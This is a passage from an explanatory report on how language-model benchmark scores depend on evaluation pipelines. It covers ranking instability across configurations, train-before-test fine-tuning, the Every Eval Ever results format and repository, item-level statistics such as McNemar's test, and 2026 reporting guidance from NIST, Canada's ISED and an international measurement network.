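where a is the model's general level, b is a shift that the configuration causes for every model alike, and d is what remains, the extent to which this configuration suits this model. In a comparison of two models in the same configuration, b cancels and d doesn't. Rankings hold when d is small compared with the gaps between models. With language models d is often large. The switch of MMLU implementation lowered LLaMA-65B's score and raised Falcon-7B's, and interactions of this kind accounted for 41 to 54 percent of the variance in Li and colleagues' experiment.

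Direct tests of ranking stability give mixed results. In Pape and colleagues' data, 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark kept the five models in the reference order, but most of those models had scores that were far apart. In the exception, two models that had been only 2.5 points apart on GPQA-Diamond swapped places, and the new leader was ahead by one question.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own model rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them and 0.25 on the other four, where the scoring software required the model to write an exact label. The two sets of rankings had only three models in common, so neither average is reliable.

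*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently, with some models moving by up to five places. They use incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, but their questions also differ, and either difference could explain the change in rankings.

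The middle of a ranking is usually the least stable part. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by how often they give unsafe answers under several benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while one in the middle, adapted for finance, moved across nine positions. Hardt's argument is least helpful for choosing between models of similar quality.

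### Training every model on the task before testing it

Hardt's explanation for the conflicting rankings starts with how the models were trained. The image models all learned from the benchmark's own training data. Language model developers choose their own training data, and some models have been trained on far more multiple-choice questions than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It can make one family of models look better than another, but it isn't cheating, because the developer may never have seen the test questions.

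Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing. After this, most reported cases of "emergence", where an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, disappeared. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that a sudden rise in OLMo's letter score during training came from learning the format.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings on different benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives an average tau of 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore disagreed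 on average about the order of 24 percent of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12 percent after.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the conflict between benchmarks. It is only indirect evidence about configurations, because the comparison is between benchmarks, not between prompts on one benchmark. Fine-tuning should teach every model the expected answer format, which would shrink d, but we can't tell how much from the average of 0.76.

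The method also requires the model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it, and a suitable training set. Fine-tuning brings back the random seeds that made BERT's scores on small tasks so erratic. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a separate training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. It reports similar gains in agreement between rankings, and more stable results than ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning benchmark.

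Fine-tuning a model before testing it also changes what the test measures. The score then reflects how good the model can become, which matters to a company that plans to adapt it to its own work. Direct evaluation is still needed when a company will use the model as delivered, and Zhang and colleagues agree that it remains useful for that purpose.

### One default, the best configuration or a range

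A single documented default takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it. It works well for a laboratory comparing its own base models during development, because those models are similar and the same quirks affect all of them. Gu and colleagues found that OLMES scores stayed stable under small changes to the wording and the solved examples. They don't claim this for chat models or tasks with written-out reasoning, which OLMES didn't cover.

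Letting each model use its best configuration makes more sense when the aim is to compare what models can do when configured well. Parupudi's figures support this approach. Using each model's highest score across the 26 configurations changes the order of only three of the 66 model pairs compared with the reference. Using each model's lowest score puts Qwen3 14B first and the four Gemma models last. Most of the conflict in model order therefore comes from configurations in which some models fail, and using the highest scores removes it by ignoring those failures.

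The best of many scores is inflated, as with BERT's random seeds, so the evaluator should choose the configuration on separate validation items and give every model the same number of tries. A high score can also come from a flaw in the pipeline, such as always listing the correct option first.

Reporting results over a range of configurations suits readers who will write their own prompts and won't tune them. Parupudi proposes publishing the whole range along with the share of items a model gets right in every configuration. That share can only fall as evaluators add configurations, and a single bad one can lower it sharply. Gemma 4 31B leads under the reference configuration, but its share is 3.7 percent, which would rank it 11th. An average is less sensitive to a single failure, but the evaluator still has to decide which configurations to include.

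In one check, Li and colleagues kept only the configurations in which the software could read at least 95 percent of every model's answers. The reversals on their benchmarks hardly changed, so unreadable answers weren't the main cause there. Applying the same filter to Parupudi's data might remove some of the digit prompts.

The most informative way to compare finished models is to average their scores over a handful of configurations that pass such a filter and report how many of those configurations reverse the models' order. Ten configurations take ten times as much computing as one. An evaluator with less computing available can assign each question one of the ten at random and use the same assignment for every model. The expected score is then the average over the ten configurations, and the computing needed is that of a single run, though with few questions per configuration the reversals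 become too noisy to count.

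## Publishing the settings and the item-level results with each score

Running every model in several configurations takes money and access that many evaluators lack. A cheaper remedy is for each group to keep its own pipeline but publish enough about every run for readers to tell which scores are comparable. SacreBLEU's version string lets readers do this for translation scores. A general solution also has to cover prompts, sampling settings and inference engines, and work for results already scattered across papers, leaderboards and log files.

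### One record format for many pipelines

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a common file format for evaluation results and a public repository that anyone can add to. The project doesn't run any models. Each record describes one evaluation run:

- the source, including whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard
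- the model, and the online service or inference engine that ran it
- the evaluation software and its version
- generation settings such as temperature and the length limit
- the score, its metric, its uncertainty and whether higher or lower is better (0.31 is a good score for toxicity and a poor one for coding)
- an optional second file with the prompt, output, correct answer and mark for every item

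Converters translate logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect into this format, and contributors have written more converters for public leaderboards. Conversion can introduce errors. For example, if an item in EleutherAI's logs has no numeric score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong, so anyone who recomputes accuracy from the converted file would count unscored items as mistakes.

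Contributors may leave most settings blank. IBM Research explains in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that this keeps valuable data in the system. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the project launched in February 2026, and contributors can also send a score to the model's Hugging Face page with a link back to the full record.

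### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

Batzner and colleagues use LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores as a worked example. The two simplified records below are filled in from Hugging Face's 2023 account.

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Hugging Face, a third party | Hugging Face, a third party |
| Model | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-65B |
| Benchmark | MMLU | MMLU |
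| Solved examples in the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Metric | accuracy, higher is better | accuracy, higher is better |
| Software | HELM | EleutherAI harness, version behind the first leaderboard |
| Score | 63.7 | 48.8 |

The software is the only listed difference, so the 15-point gap comes from the pipeline.

A reader comparing LLaMA-65B with Falcon-40B can use such records to see that Falcon's 52.7 came from EleutherAI's harness and LLaMA's 63.7 from HELM, and so avoid comparing those two scores. But the two programs rank these models in opposite orders, and to decide which program's ranking to use, the reader has to know how each one determines a model's answer.

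### What 230,000 results contain

By May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 source formats. The model count is too high because the same model can appear under several names. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has another 604.

About 71 percent of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers leave out many details. The table shows how often contributors could fill in each field, averaged over the 31 formats.

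| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of items behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |

These averages give a small leaderboard the same weight as the whole collection of papers. The service is missing or unknown in 98 percent of individual results, so for most of the repository, nobody can establish that two scores are comparable. Batzner and colleagues had to build the repository to show how bad this problem was, and that may be its most useful finding so far.

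Combining sources also exposed different metrics that share a name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, but some programs average the prediction error over tokens and others over words. On the WikiText dataset, OPT-6.7B scores 10.9 per token and 12.3 per word, while Llama-2-7B scores 5.5 and 8.8. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. These figures imply that Llama's tokenizer splits the average word into 1.28 tokens and OPT's into 1.05, so part of Llama's advantage per token comes from predicting smaller pieces.

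A third comparison concerns agents on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2 to 77.8 percent and lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51.1 to 42.2 percent. Batzner and colleagues conclude that the effect of a scaffold can depend on the model. The percentages are out of 45 tasks, so the gain is 16 tasks and the loss is four. Whichever tasks each run solved, the gain is significant by McNemar's test and the loss is not. Claude Code clearly helped Opus 4.5 more than Opus 4.1, but the data don't show that it hurt Opus 4.1.

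### What item-level results add

Suppose model A scores 80 percent and model B scores 83 percent on the same 200 items. B leads by six items, 166 to 160. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the two percentages alone, is 3.9 points, so the lead looks like noise. Anyone with the item-level results can run McNemar's test, whose result depends on how many items only one of the models got right.

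| Disagreements | Only A right | Only B right | Test statistic | Significant (above 3.84)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.17 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 3.13 | no |
| 28 | 11 | 17 | 0.89 | no |
| 60 | 27 | 33 | 0.42 | no |

A model and a lightly modified copy of it might disagree on six of 200 items. For two separately developed models, the formula that Card and colleagues fitted to GLUE results predicts about 28 disagreements, so B's lead would almost certainly not be statistically significant.

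The item-level file matters more on a somewhat larger test. With 800 items and the same percentages, B leads by 24. If the models disagree on the same share of items as before, now 112, the statistic is 4.7 and the lead is significant. A reader with only the two percentages would calculate a lead of 1.5 standard errors and dismiss it.

Item-level results also show whether two runs used the same items. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and matched their results to HELM's published ones by a hash, a code computed from the text of each prompt and its correct answer. The items matched for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. In those, both runs had 1,000 items numbered the same way and used the same random seed and instructions, but they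 had no items in common. An update to pandas, a widely used data-handling library, had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. A paired test that matched items by number would have compared answers to different questions.

HELM's published outputs for Pythia-6.9B on a reasoning benchmark were all empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break. HELM treated the line break as a signal to stop and cut off everything after it. In the rerun, the model gave non-empty answers and scored low but above zero. Readers could not have spotted this fault from the average score alone, because a weak model could plausibly score zero on a hard test.

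Saved outputs also let a third party apply a different answer-extraction rule or metric without paying for another run. And with results from many models, statisticians can estimate how hard each item is. Batzner and colleagues fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An item that strong models miss and weak ones get right fits this curve badly and may have a wrong answer key. NIST tested a related family of statistical models on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these methods measure uncertainty more precisely than current ones. Researchers can do this kind of analysis with OpenEval, an item-level archive of more than 8 million responses to 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks.

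### How common good practice is

Few researchers report even the uncertainty of an average score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, nearly all between 2020 and 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The figure is approximate because the 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The survey also leaves out model announcements, where companies publish most of their scores. But others usually follow the example of a benchmark's creators when reporting results on it, so the low share matters more than it would in a random sample of papers.

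### Official guidance

Government bodies began to publish reporting advice in 2026. In January NIST released a draft called AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement, describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary use. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and not to claim more than the benchmark supports.

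The NIST AI 800-2 draft only suggests reporting item-level results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and notes that the draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how each task's result varies over repeated runs. Two agents can both succeed 70 percent of the time, but if one always fails on the same tasks, its users can plan around those failures.

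In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. Keeping logs is less demanding than publishing them, but it still allows a later audit.

The network also recommends tuning prompts on 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark's items and reporting the score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. This prevents the inflation that comes from choosing settings on the test items, but it makes scores on small benchmarks much less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so only 40 to 60 would be left for scoring, and the standard error at 80 percent accuracy would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. For a benchmark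 this small, tuning on similar questions from another source would be better.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), goes further on publication, making transparency the default and proposing confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74 to 89 percent. This overlaps with the interval for a model that gets 87, so there may be no reason to think the second is better. That conclusion is right because a lead of four questions can never pass McNemar's test. But a lead can be significant even when the intervals overlap, as with scores of 83 and 90 if the models' results differ on nine questions or fewer.

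### Withheld settings, leaked items and runs that never match

Companies can ignore this advice and keep their prompts private. Batzner and colleagues expect developers to keep omitting settings for proprietary systems, and outsiders often can't reconstruct them. Epoch AI never found out why its GPQA score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points below Anthropic's. Open projects can omit details too. To explain Pythia's empty answers, Batzner and colleagues had to search HELM's older files and source code, which indicated that the original run had used an outside hosting company.

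Publishing every prompt and answer also creates a risk that developers will train on them, deliberately or not. ISED warns that developers can also use released items to generate similar training data, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the test set reduces the risk substantially. NIST has started a testing programme, AITE, which does not expose models to the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

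Evaluators can keep the questions secret and still publish a right-or-wrong mark for each numbered item. Those marks are enough for a paired comparison or an estimate of item difficulty, though outsiders can't check the answer key or rescore the outputs. Evaluators who won't release the marks can publish the number of items on which each pair of models disagrees, which is enough to run McNemar's test when combined with the two scores. The item numbers should be arbitrary, not hashes of the question and answer. If the questions are public and only the answers are secret, anyone can find an answer by hashing the question with each option until the result matches the published code.

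Complete records may also show only that no two runs are comparable. If one developer tests its model with Claude Code and another uses Codex, documenting both runs fully still doesn't show how much of the difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Someone would have to run one of the models with the other scaffold. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating everything in the repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, and they think the upper part of that range is more realistic. They assume short questions and answers, so running agents and reasoning models would cost far more.

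Matching runs are scarce in the repository as well. Its 230,000 results would cover less than half a percent of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, or about ten results per model on average. One large exception is a block of 27,444 results from Hugging Face's retired leaderboard, which works out to 4,574 models run on the same six tests through one pipeline.
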